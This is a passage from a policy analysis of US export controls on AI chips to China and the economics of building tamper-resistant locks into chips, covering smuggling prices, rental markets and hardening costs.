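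On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the negotiators needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill, and Congress expected to release the text within days. Both chambers would still have to pass the bill, and the president would have to sign it.

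The other two bills would affect other routes. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the negotiators have added language on remote access to chips overseas. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of the machines China needs to make more of its own advanced chips.

Combining chip locks with export enforcement makes sense if companies can substitute one route to compute for another. Tracking alone would not raise costs for a company that can get enough of Huawei's 950DTs, which are probably already cheaper to use than smuggled B300s, but it could matter a great deal to a company that can't.

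### The arguments over the bill

Supporters mainly argue that smuggling is widespread and current enforcement can't stop it. FDD Action cites a Reuters report from February 2026 that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, but at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he acknowledged the smuggling of computers with Nvidia chips.

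The sponsors also argue that tracking would allow looser rules elsewhere, and *Chip Security Act* (Rep. Huizenga's office, 2025) says it could lead to faster and larger shipments to more international partners. Looser rules could work against the bill's purpose if the tracking is weak. Suppose they put more chips within smugglers' reach and cut the cost of smuggling from $20,000 to $12,000, while the location check adds only $2,250. Smuggling would then cost $14,250, less than before the bill.

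The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other US chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In a July 2025 letter, it and other industry groups had asked for a technical feasibility review before any legislation. Transformer reports that another objection at the time was that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years.

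The industry's case is weakest where it doubts that chip tracking is feasible. In an MIT Technology Review interview relayed by Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment. But two weeks later Nvidia announced that it would require overseas cloud companies to use its own location tool. IAPS thinks that a software-only system would be feasible soon and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The association's argument is stronger when it calls these checks "untested", because nobody has shown that they work against a determined smuggler.

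Nvidia has said publicly that it worries customers outside China will distrust and avoid chips that report to the United States. Chinese officials questioned the security of its chips after the bill appeared. Opponents of the bill say these other customers might buy from Huawei instead. Few could do so soon, because Huawei makes too few chips. Any Ascend chips they did buy would be unavailable to Chinese companies, although the income would help Huawei expand later.

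Foster plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect. If the licences covered every new chip, a smuggler's customer would have to break a lock as well as pay for the smuggling.

### Who would act on the alarms

The Bureau of Industry and Security had a budget of $191 million and roughly 500 to 600 employees in the 2024 fiscal year. That budget and staff had to cover all US controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, from machine tools to chemicals, not just AI chips.

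The bill would add little to this. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version would require ten more full-time employees at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million in total through 2031. Congress would have to approve the money separately. At early December prices, the markup on one smuggled B300 server would cover the employees' combined cost for a year.

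Those employees would write the rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress. The estimate doesn't mention any extra staff to inspect data centres abroad. The office also expects very few additional people or companies to face penalties. If that is right, smugglers will have more reason to fear losing their supply of chips than being prosecuted.

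Location checks could give these employees a lot of extra work. If a million chips each answered one check a day, and one check in 10,000 failed by mistake, the system would produce 100 false alarms a day. IAPS therefore proposes flagging a chip only after a consistent pattern of suspicious results over hours or days. Investigators could also group the alarms by data centre, because a network fault usually affects many chips at once.

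Nvidia can do some of the enforcement itself, and it can refuse to sell without proving a crime. Its recent measures include on-site inspections (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*) and a compliance chief who will report to Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, cites a report that cloud companies must also name their customers before Nvidia allocates them any chips. In Southeast Asia, cloud companies must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

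These measures are new, and Nvidia hasn't said when the location requirement will start. Even if all the chips Fleet Intelligence covers so far were B300s, they would provide only about 1% of the computing power Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026.

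## How does the benchmark move while a chip is in service?

Years before anyone buys a governed chip, its designers have to decide how hard it will be to break, because they can't change its circuits or enclosure once it has left the factory. Meanwhile, a seller in Shenzhen can change the price of a smuggled server overnight. By the time the chip is in use, the other routes to compute may cost several times more or less than when the designers chose.

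### How long the protection has to last

Suppose designers settle a chip's physical protection at the start of 2027. Major design changes usually take two to three years, so the chip would go on sale in 2029 or 2030 and could then run for most of a decade. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) notes that Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and that Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight. Both companies retired the chips for reasons other than failure. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has signed contracts for its A100s into 2029, nine years after it deployed them. A chip designed in 2027 might still be running in 2039.

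Few chips seem to wear out in less than nine years. Zeoli cites a cluster of 608 H100s whose operators replaced about two cards in 146 days, or 0.82% per year. At that rate, 93% of the cards would survive nine years, although this extrapolates from few replacements over a short period.

A developer at the frontier will want newer chips long before then. But Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for running downloadable models keeps older chips useful for longer, so the locks on old chips may matter most for serving models.

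### What happened to prices in November 2026

BIS announced its rule on remote access on 15 November 2026, and the rule took effect four days later. The table shows prices before and after. Extra costs are per H100-equivalent over three years, compared with legally bought B300s.

| Date | Rent for one B300, per hour | Extra cost of renting | Price of a smuggled B300 server | Extra cost of smuggling |
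|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $4.55 | $18,000 | – | – |
| September 2026 | – | – | $2.0–2.2 million | $81,000–92,000 |
| End of October to early November | $7.72 | $55,000 | $2.8 million | $125,000 |
| 24–25 November | $7.19 | $49,000 | $3.0–3.4 million | $136,000–158,000 |

The rents come from *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (The Business Times, 2026), which cites an index from Liquid Compute, a New York startup building an exchange for computing capacity. Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, says Asian operators who had counted on Chinese customers now have spare capacity and are trying to sell it to Americans.

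Jain says rents were already falling in October, so the rule can't have started the fall. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) shows that the fall didn't affect every chip, with rents rising by 2.1% for H100s and 14.7% for H200s in the week to 28 November. It suggests that customers may have expected more B300s to become available. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, but Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, cites a Taiwanese report that new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive.

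Even the level of rents is uncertain. EconoTimes gives $10.85 an hour for a B300, about 50% more than Liquid Compute's figure. At that rent, the extra cost of renting would be $92,000 instead of $49,000.

The fall in advertised rents mainly helped customers who were still free to rent. A Chinese company that wants a large lease now needs an operator with a US licence, however low the rent is. Inside China, rents rose by almost 10% in about two weeks after the rule. A Chinese customer that stays below the limit of about 750 H100s could still rent abroad at the lower price, but it would save only about $6,000 per H100-equivalent over three years. Some operators may turn away even small Chinese customers. According to Stan, Malaysia has told 117 approved data-centre projects to comply with the rule.

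Hourly prices also don't account for delays. EconoTimes reports that the US limits could delay the release of Z.AI's GLM-5.5 model from November into 2027 and lengthen the gap between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more.

The price of smuggled servers roughly tripled between April and early November, before the rule existed. It then rose another 7% to 21% by late November, and was at the lower end of that range in early December. Some buyers may have expected the rule and bought early, so we can't tell from these dates how much of the rise the rule caused.

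The cost gap between the two routes widened during November. Early in the month, smuggling cost about $70,000 more per H100-equivalent than renting at the index price. By late November, the difference was $87,000 to $109,000. Stan reports that owners outside China were selling thousands of B300s meant for data centres with Chinese customers, and that one owner told the marketplace GPU Mart it was selling because of the rule. Shalev (2026) reports in *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen* that a server in Shenzhen cost over five times the US price. A smuggler who could buy from those owners and sell in Shenzhen would make more than before.

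### The slower changes

**Domestic chips** should lower the benchmark as supply grows, but Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei's output will grow by only about 7% a year through 2028 if it relies on Chinese memory. In 2025 SemiAnalysis cited reports that factories it believes Huawei owns could together make more than SMIC by 2026. But extra factories won't raise output much while memory is the bottleneck. For now prices are rising, and Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months.

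If China could no longer rent compute abroad, those prices could rise further. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate that China rents 23% of its computing power abroad. If ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total computing power is right, that is about 620,000 H100-equivalents, or 70% of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. In the longer run, stricter controls may increase domestic supply. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that the rollout of Chinese chips seemed to accelerate as US controls tightened.

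Chips normally lose value as they age, which gives attackers less reason to unlock them, but old chips have recently gained value. The rent for an H100 rose by 22% in a month, to $3.28 an hour in early September, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Attackers still have a reason to prefer newer chips, which provide more compute per chip. If any chip costs $10,000 to unlock, an H100's worth of compute costs $10,000 from an H100 but $4,400 from a B300. Designers therefore have to make each generation harder to break to keep the same protection per unit of compute.

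**Better algorithms** matter most for an attacker with a fixed goal. If algorithms improve 2.7-fold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a job that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 510 in three years, few enough to fit in a single data centre below the US limit. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, it would need about 1,700.

**The law** has changed direction about every seven months since the start of 2025. The United States issued a worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025 and said in May that it wouldn't enforce the scheme, as Morrison Foerster recounts. In January 2026 it opened the way to H200 sales in return for 25% of the revenue, and in November it restricted remote access. At that pace, the law would change direction about 15 times during nine years of a chip's service. The next change could come soon, because the US–China trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, as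 Garcia Herrero notes.

Routes can also open or close without a new law. *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reported in September that Nvidia had sent chips to China under tight controls after months of almost no sales. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s there two months later. Enforcement can weaken quietly too. Shalev reports that the Commerce Department moved some export-control agents to the security detail of its secretary, Howard Lutnick.

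### AI tools and the cost of an attack

AI tools could make tampering cheaper while the cost of the other routes to compute stays the same. Much of the cost of developing an attack is skilled work, such as searching firmware for flaws or working out what a circuit does from microscope images. AI agents could do more of this work as they improve. They would save less on the cost of attacking each chip, because the attacker would still have to pay for ion-beam time and replace ruined chips.

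Nobody has measured how fast AI is lowering the cost of developing an attack, so suppose it halves that cost every year. An attack that costs $100 million to develop in 2027 would cost $6.25 million in 2031. With unlocking at $2,000 per chip and a benchmark of $20,000, the break-even point would fall from 5,600 chips to about 350. If unlocking cost $30,000 per chip, the attack still wouldn't be worthwhile at any scale. Cheaper research therefore strengthens the case for protection that forces the attacker to do new physical work on every chip.

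The manufacturer can use the same tools to find flaws before it sells a chip, and to repair firmware afterwards. But it can't repair circuits it has already sold, and attackers will have years to use better tools on them. Smartcards also became easier to attack as laboratory equipment improved.

### Two policies over five years

For a Chinese company that wants 50,000 H100-equivalents for training, Huawei's 950DT sets the benchmark at about $114,000 per useful H100-equivalent at the end of 2026. That is the 950DT's total cost of $152,000 minus the $38,000 total cost of legally bought B300s. The projections keep the B300 figure constant.

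Under the first policy, the United States keeps large leases closed and pushes the extra cost of smuggling above $200,000. Companies that used to rent now compete for Huawei's chips, so the total cost of using them rises by 20% in 2027. It then falls by 25% a year as production grows and the software improves.

Under the second, the United States resumes H200 sales in 2027, Beijing lets the chips in, and the company can get as many as it needs for an extra $11,000 each. Huawei has fewer customers, so the total cost of using its chips stays at $152,000 in 2027 and then falls by only 10% a year. The last column uses the same assumptions until the start of 2029, when the United States stops the sales and closes the other foreign routes.

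| Year | Routes closed | Sales reopened | Sales reopened, then stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | $114,000 | $114,000 | $114,000 |
| 2027 | $144,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| 2028 | $99,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| 2029 | $64,000 | $11,000 | $85,000 |
| 2030 | $39,000 | $11,000 | $73,000 |
| 2031 | $19,000 | $11,000 | $62,000 |

The first column depends mostly on Huawei's progress. If the cost of using its chips fell by 10% a year instead of 25%, the benchmark in 2031 would be $81,000 instead of $19,000. The reopened path is less sensitive, though the US government's 25% share could matter. If Nvidia raised its prices enough to recover all of that share, each H200 would cost up to $12,500 more.

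When the routes close, the benchmark peaks in 2027, before anyone could sell a chip with newly designed protection. Only firmware locks on existing chips could be ready by then. These are the weakest kind of lock, and they would be in use when attackers had the most to gain from breaking them.

A reversal is more dangerous than the last column suggests. Suppose the H200s came with operating licences, and the United States stops renewing them when it stops the sales. The company already owns the chips, so it can now either unlock them or pay about $123,000 per H100-equivalent to replace them with Huawei chips. Running each H200 for three years costs about $4,500, so unlocking is the cheaper option if it costs less than about $119,000. Two years earlier, when the company bought the chips, the benchmark was $11,000.

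### What to build in and what to leave to firmware

Designers should therefore plan for the highest benchmark likely while the chip still matters, instead of the one on the day of sale:

required cost of tampering = highest likely value of min(*B*, *V*) between the first sale and the end of the chip's useful life

*B* is the attacker's benchmark at each moment, including the full cost of replacing the chip if the attacker already owns it. *V* is what the compute is worth to the attacker. The lower of the two sets the requirement, because an attacker won't pay more for compute than it is worth.

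If the routes stay closed, the benchmark for a chip that goes on sale in 2029 peaks at $64,000. If sales have reopened, the benchmark is only $11,000 at first, but after a reversal in 2031 the chip's owners would have to pay about $95,000 to replace it. Given how often US policy has changed, designers should treat a reversal as likely and plan for the $95,000, as long as the compute is worth that much.

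The parts that raise the attacker's cost per chip, such as an enclosure or thousands of separate security blocks, have to be built in from the start. So do some smaller parts. Ansari notes that the blocks in Petrie's design would keep their public keys in memory that no one can rewrite. If someone steals the matching private key, the manufacturer can switch to another key pair only if it put a spare public key in the chip. The chip also needs a counter that only goes up, so that an attacker can't reinstall old firmware with a known flaw.

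Firmware can hold the settings that should change with the benchmark. For example, a licence could last a year while legal chips are plentiful and 30 days once they become scarce. If the authority then stopped issuing licences, owners would have at most 30 days of use left instead of up to a year. A firmware update could also make location checks more frequent or change how the chip responds to a failure. But anyone who stole the key that signs updates could remove the lock from every chip at once, so the hardware should limit what an update can change.

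Growing domestic supply is the main argument against building for the peak. The development times that Ansari cites imply that if work on governed chips started now, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then Chinese buyers may be able to get what they need from Huawei. In the first column, a lock that costs $95,000 to break would be five times as strong as necessary by 2031. If the lock also made the chip more expensive or harder to cool, it would give customers elsewhere a reason to buy from Huawei too.

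That argument assumes that the cost of using Huawei's chips falls 25% a year, which is much more optimistic than Epoch AI's forecast of slow growth in output. A manufacturer that expects Huawei to catch up quickly should still include the spare keys and the counter, which take up little space. It has more reason to save on expensive enclosures, especially for chips it will sell only to customers who are unlikely to lose their licences.

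## How much hardening is worth paying for?

The benchmark gives chip designers a target for the cost of tampering, but reaching that target may cost more than it is worth. Hardening pays off only if an attacker who would have unlocked chips takes another route or gives up, and does less harm as a result. For one attacker, the most a defender should spend is

limit on the defender's budget = *p* × (harm if the attacker tampers − harm if it takes its next-best option)

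Here *p* is the chance that the attacker would have broken the old lock but won't break the hardened one. With several attackers, the defender adds up the results for each.

### Harm averted and cost imposed

The attacker's added cost is only a rough stand-in for the harm that hardening averts, but it is much easier to estimate. In an invented example, a manufacturer sells a million governed chips at $30,000 each, and an attacker wants to unlock 50,000 of them. Tampering costs an extra $10,000 per chip, and the next-best route costs an extra $20,000. Hardening that adds $10,000 to the cost of tampering brings it up to the benchmark. Unlocking all 50,000 chips then costs the attacker $500 million more, which is $500 for each of the million chips sold.

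But the manufacturer can't conclude that it should spend up to $500 per chip, because the attacker's loss isn't the defender's gain. Suppose 50,000 unlocked chips would do $3 billion of harm, spread evenly over the next four years and in proportion to the number of chips:

| Attacker's response to hardening | Extra cost to the attacker | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| Pays more and gets the same compute | $500 million | None |
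| Pays more and gets the same compute a year later | $500 million | $750 million |
| Has only $2 billion, so gets 40,000 chips' worth | None | $600 million |
| Gives up | None | $3 billion |

If the attacker pays more, the defender gains nothing from the $500 million unless the attacker would have spent that money on something else harmful, such as weapons. If the attacker gives up, hardening would be worth as much as $3,000 per chip. A rich state probably belongs near the top of the table, and a company with a fixed budget in the third row.

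If tampering had already cost $15,000 per chip, the same hardening would raise the attacker's cost by only $5,000 per chip, or $250 million in total, because the attacker would switch to the next-best route once tampering cost $20,000 per chip.

The attacker in the example wants only 5% of the chips, but every chip carries the lock, so the defender pays for 20 locks for each chip the attacker wants. If the manufacturer hardened only the 200,000 chips it sells in high-risk countries, the $500 million would come to $2,500 per chip. CNAS suggested starting in a similar way, with firmware licences on chips bound for places where diversion is likely. But smugglers could then buy chips without the lock in other countries.

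### Gordon and Loeb's 37%

In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of how much a company should spend to protect a set of data. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains how it works. *L* is what the company loses if someone breaks in, and *v* is the chance of a break-in without further spending, so the expected loss is *vL*. Spending an amount *z* lowers the chance to *S*(*z*, *v*). The company should choose the *z* that minimises

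*S*(*z*, *v*) × *L* + *z*

At that point, one more dollar of spending would reduce the expected loss by one dollar. Gordon and Loeb tried two families of formulas for *S* and found that the best spending never exceeded 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

For governed chips, *L* should be the harm averted by pushing the attacker to another route. If that harm is $1 billion and the chance of tampering without hardening is 40%, the expected loss is $400 million. The 37% rule then limits spending on hardening to $147 million, or $147 per chip for a million chips.

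The best amount can be much lower. In one of Gordon and Loeb's families, each additional sum of a given size halves the remaining chance of a break-in. The best spending depends on how large that sum is:

| Spending that halves the chance | Best total spending | Remaining chance of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $76 million | 3% |
| $100 million | $147 million | 14% |
| $250 million | $37 million | 36% |
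| $300 million | Nothing | 40% |

A little money buys enough protection when protection is cheap, but it isn't worth buying when it is very expensive. *Investing in Cybersecurity* makes the related point that a company may do better to spend more on protecting data with a medium risk of a break-in than on protecting data with a high risk.

The 37% rule depends mainly on the assumption of diminishing returns, which means that each dollar does less good than the one before. The model also assumes that spending can bring the risk close to zero but never eliminate it. Other mathematicians have since extended the rule to many more formulas, but it isn't universal. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed a case that meets all of the original conditions and calls for spending almost 50% of the expected loss. With a slightly weaker condition on how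 smoothly the risk falls, the best spending can approach 100%.

Chip locks may not have diminishing returns. An attacker who compares routes will keep tampering as long as it costs less than the benchmark. Suppose it takes $300 million of hardening to raise the cost of tampering to the benchmark, and the expected loss is $400 million. Spending $100 million would avert none of that loss, while spending $300 million would avert all of it. The best choice is then to spend $300 million, which is 75% of the expected loss and about twice the 37% rule's limit. With many attackers whose benchmarks differ, each increase in tamper resistance diverts a few more of them, so the returns are smoother and the 37% rule may be a reasonable guide again.

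The limit also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose Nvidia would bear $50 million of the $1 billion loss, through damage to its reputation, and other people would bear the rest. With a 40% chance of tampering, Nvidia's own expected loss is $20 million, so under the rule it should spend at most $7.4 million. A later version of the model also counts other people's losses, which brings the limit back to $147 million. A manufacturer will therefore spend too little unless a government pays the difference or requires the extra spending.

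Willemson also points out that the model leaves out the attacker's costs, and that it isn't clear how to convert the defender's spending into them. For AI chips, nobody has published what it would cost a manufacturer to make tampering $10,000 more expensive. There are only estimates for some of the parts.

### What hardening costs the defender

Location verification is the cheapest measure. IAPS estimates that set-up and several years' operation would cost less than $1 million, assuming a few dozen landmark servers. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $12.5 million to $62.5 million over five years. A demonstration on H100s used ordinary Google cloud servers, so a real system might not require buying dedicated ones. If a million chips share the system, even the highest figure is only about $63 per chip. But these checks mostly make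 it harder to move chips unnoticed and do little to prevent someone from unlocking them.

If the thousands of security blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* reduced a chip's computing power by half a percent, in line with the area they take up, the loss would be worth $150 on a $30,000 chip. Larger blocks would cost proportionally more.

A separate guarantee processor could slow the chip down more. It would have to encrypt data leaving the enclosure, which Petrie and Aarne estimate takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100 can exchange 900 billion bytes a second with its neighbours, so encrypting all that data would take about 3% of its peak arithmetic, worth roughly $1,000. Dedicated circuits could avoid most of that. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out how much performance a chip would lose if all its data had to pass through such a processor.

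Sealing an enclosure also adds repair costs, because opening it to replace a chip would defeat its purpose. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips, much as solid-state drives include spare memory. At the failure rate that Zeoli cites for H100s, 0.82% a year, about three chips in a 72-chip rack would fail over five years. With six spares, about 97% of racks would keep their full capacity for that long. The spares cost $2,500 per working chip, but the owner of an open rack would need to buy about three replacements anyway, so sealing the rack costs about $1,250 extra per chip. This estimate covers only chip failures. A coolant leak that forced the owner to write off the whole rack would cost over $2 million.

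Spares also fit easily into Nvidia's racks, where the chips communicate through central switches. They work less well in Google's systems, which connect chips in a grid, because one dead chip disrupts the routes between the others.

Locks can also fail when nobody is attacking them. If the sensors in an enclosure destroyed one chip in 1,000 by mistake each year, the annual cost would average $30 per chip. If the licensing service broke down and a million chips stopped for a day, the owners would lose $72 million of computing at $3 per chip-hour. Petrie therefore recommends licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore the connection or deliver new licences another way. He also wants backup copies of the signing keys in several countries, since the chips would never work again if someone destroyed every copy.

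CNAS estimates that development takes 18 months to four years. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an Institute for Progress essay, proposes a three-year research programme costing around $30 million to produce a mature prototype. Manufacturers would then have to pay to turn the prototype into a product. If the extra work delayed a new chip, rivals could take some of its sales.

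The next table puts these costs side by side for a million chips. The outage and the lost sales are invented.

| Item | Cost per chip |
|---|---|
| Research programme to reach a prototype | $30 |
| Location checks for five years | Under $1 to $63 |
| One day without licences | $72 |
| Thousands of security blocks | $150 |
| Loss of 1% of sales, at $20,000 profit per chip | $200 |
| Spare chips for sealed racks | $1,250 |

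In the example, hardening added $500 per chip to the attacker's costs. Sealed racks alone would cost more than twice that. Everything else in the table adds up to about $515, and lost sales are the largest share of it.

Customers might pay for part of the hardening. In a December 2024 paper, CNAS points out that AI developers already want more secure hardware to protect their models, and that much of the same research would also serve chip governance. If buyers would pay $200 extra for a chip that protects their model weights better, the benefit of stopping unauthorised use has to justify only the remaining cost.

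The official cost estimate for the Chip Security Act leaves out most of these items. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill's mandates to cost companies less than $214 million a year, the threshold above which US law treats such costs as large. This estimate covers only companies that have to answer the Commerce Department's requests for information. The office doesn't count security mechanisms required for an export licence as a mandate, because exporters have no right to a licence.

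### Reasons to go beyond the benchmark

Since nobody knows what an AI chip's lock would cost to break, designers who aim exactly for the benchmark could easily fall short of it. If their estimates might be twice the true cost, they should aim for $40,000 to be sure of reaching $20,000. That margin is sensible when it is cheap, but a thicker enclosure doesn't protect against a software flaw or a stolen key, which are the largest uncertainties. Spending the money on looking for flaws probably does more good. Besides a public prize, CNAS recommends "red teams", who attack a system on the defender's behalf. Spread over a million chips, a $10 million prize would cost $10 per chip.

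A class break is another reason for caution, because the manufacturer may be unable to repair it. This is a good argument for using separate keys and spare keys, but a weaker one for making each chip more expensive to open, since a class break bypasses that expense. Each key also has to cover a small batch of chips. If each key covers 100,000 chips, an attacker who wants 50,000 chips needs to steal only one key. If each covers 10,000, the attacker needs at least five keys and has to own the chips that match them.

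Even a complete class break does limited damage if the attacker could have got the same compute elsewhere. The defender loses only the difference between the harm from the unlocked chips and the harm from the next-best route.

Governments might also allow more exports if chips had better locks. CNAS proposed promising chip companies access to more foreign markets if they built in certain security features, and IFP argues that such features could make broad exports feasible. Suppose a lock made it acceptable to sell another 200,000 chips at a profit of $20,000 each. That $4 billion profit would justify far more hardening than the $500 million cost to the attacker would.

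But the extra exports would also make tampering more attractive. The $100 million attack from the earlier example costs $22,000 per chip for an attacker who can get only 5,000 chips, but $2,500 per chip for one who can get 200,000. A lock strong enough for today's exports may therefore be far too weak for the larger exports it is meant to allow. Governments could start with small sales and allow more as the lock survives serious attempts to break it. CNAS suggested licences of this kind, which would allow exports to riskier destinations as the security features improved.

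The best reason to start work early is that a future treaty could close the other routes to compute, and the locks on chips would then have to be much stronger. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* estimates that very high physical security could take several years to develop, so work may have to begin long before governments need it. But the paper also says that inspections and other simple measures could make such chips unnecessary if the main states trusted each other enough.

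Research also costs much less than installation. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a treaty under which a finished design would avert $1 billion of harm. The design is worth $50 million on average, more than the $30 million research programme. Sealing a million chips in racks now, at $1,250 each, would cost $1.25 billion. At the same 5% chance, sealing them would be worthwhile only if it averted at least $25 billion of harm under the treaty. But if sealing waits for a treaty, inspectors would have to watch all the chips sold before then until their owners retired them.

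The benchmark can also give each defender an excuse not to improve. Suppose tampering and smuggling each cost an attacker an extra $20,000 per chip and renting costs an extra $25,000. The chip designer can say that a better lock is pointless because attackers would smuggle, and the customs service can say that more inspections are pointless because attackers would tamper. Each is right that spending more on its own would achieve nothing. But if both raised the extra cost of their route to $25,000, an attacker who wanted 50,000 chips would have to pay $250 million more. One authority should therefore compare all the defences it can influence and decide who has to improve.

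### Reasons to stop short of it

Buyers may distrust a chip that someone else can switch off. CNAS cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device from the US National Security Agency that was supposed to improve security but had a back door for government officials. In the million-chip example, if such distrust cost the manufacturer 2.5% of its sales, the loss would be $500 per chip, as much as the hardening costs the attacker.

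A stronger lock can increase distrust, because an honest owner who fears that Washington will cut off its licences has a reason to prefer a lock it could remove. Designers can address some of this distrust without weakening the lock. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes an open-source guarantee processor that anyone can examine, and a rule that several states must approve any change to what the chips allow. Alternatively, the chips could prove how their owners use them but be unable to block any use. This would give governments no new power to coerce anyone, but an unlicensed chip would keep working.

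Weak protection may also be enough to stop many attackers. IAPS compares imperfect location checks to an e-mail spam filter, which catches most junk mail though skilled senders can get past it. Similarly, Ansari suggests adapting the performance counters already on chips for domestic rules, where data-centre operators mostly cooperate, and reserving sealed guarantee processors for uses that need more assurance. A government mainly worried about careless or opportunistic companies might reasonably choose the cheaper measure.

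Where inspectors have access, tamper evidence can replace some tamper resistance. Petrie and Aarne expect enclosures that only reveal tampering to be simpler and quicker to build, since they probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Seals and cameras from nuclear inspections should be fairly easy to adapt, and most data centres already have cameras. Some Cold War seals could be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to do this unnoticed on a large share of a data centre's chips.

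The attacker in the example has to tamper with 5% of a million chips, so inspectors who examined 100 at random and recognised every broken seal would have a 99% chance of finding at least one tampered chip. At $5,000 per inspection, that would cost 50 cents for each chip sold. Expensive hardening is therefore easiest to justify for chips that are likely to end up where inspectors can't go.
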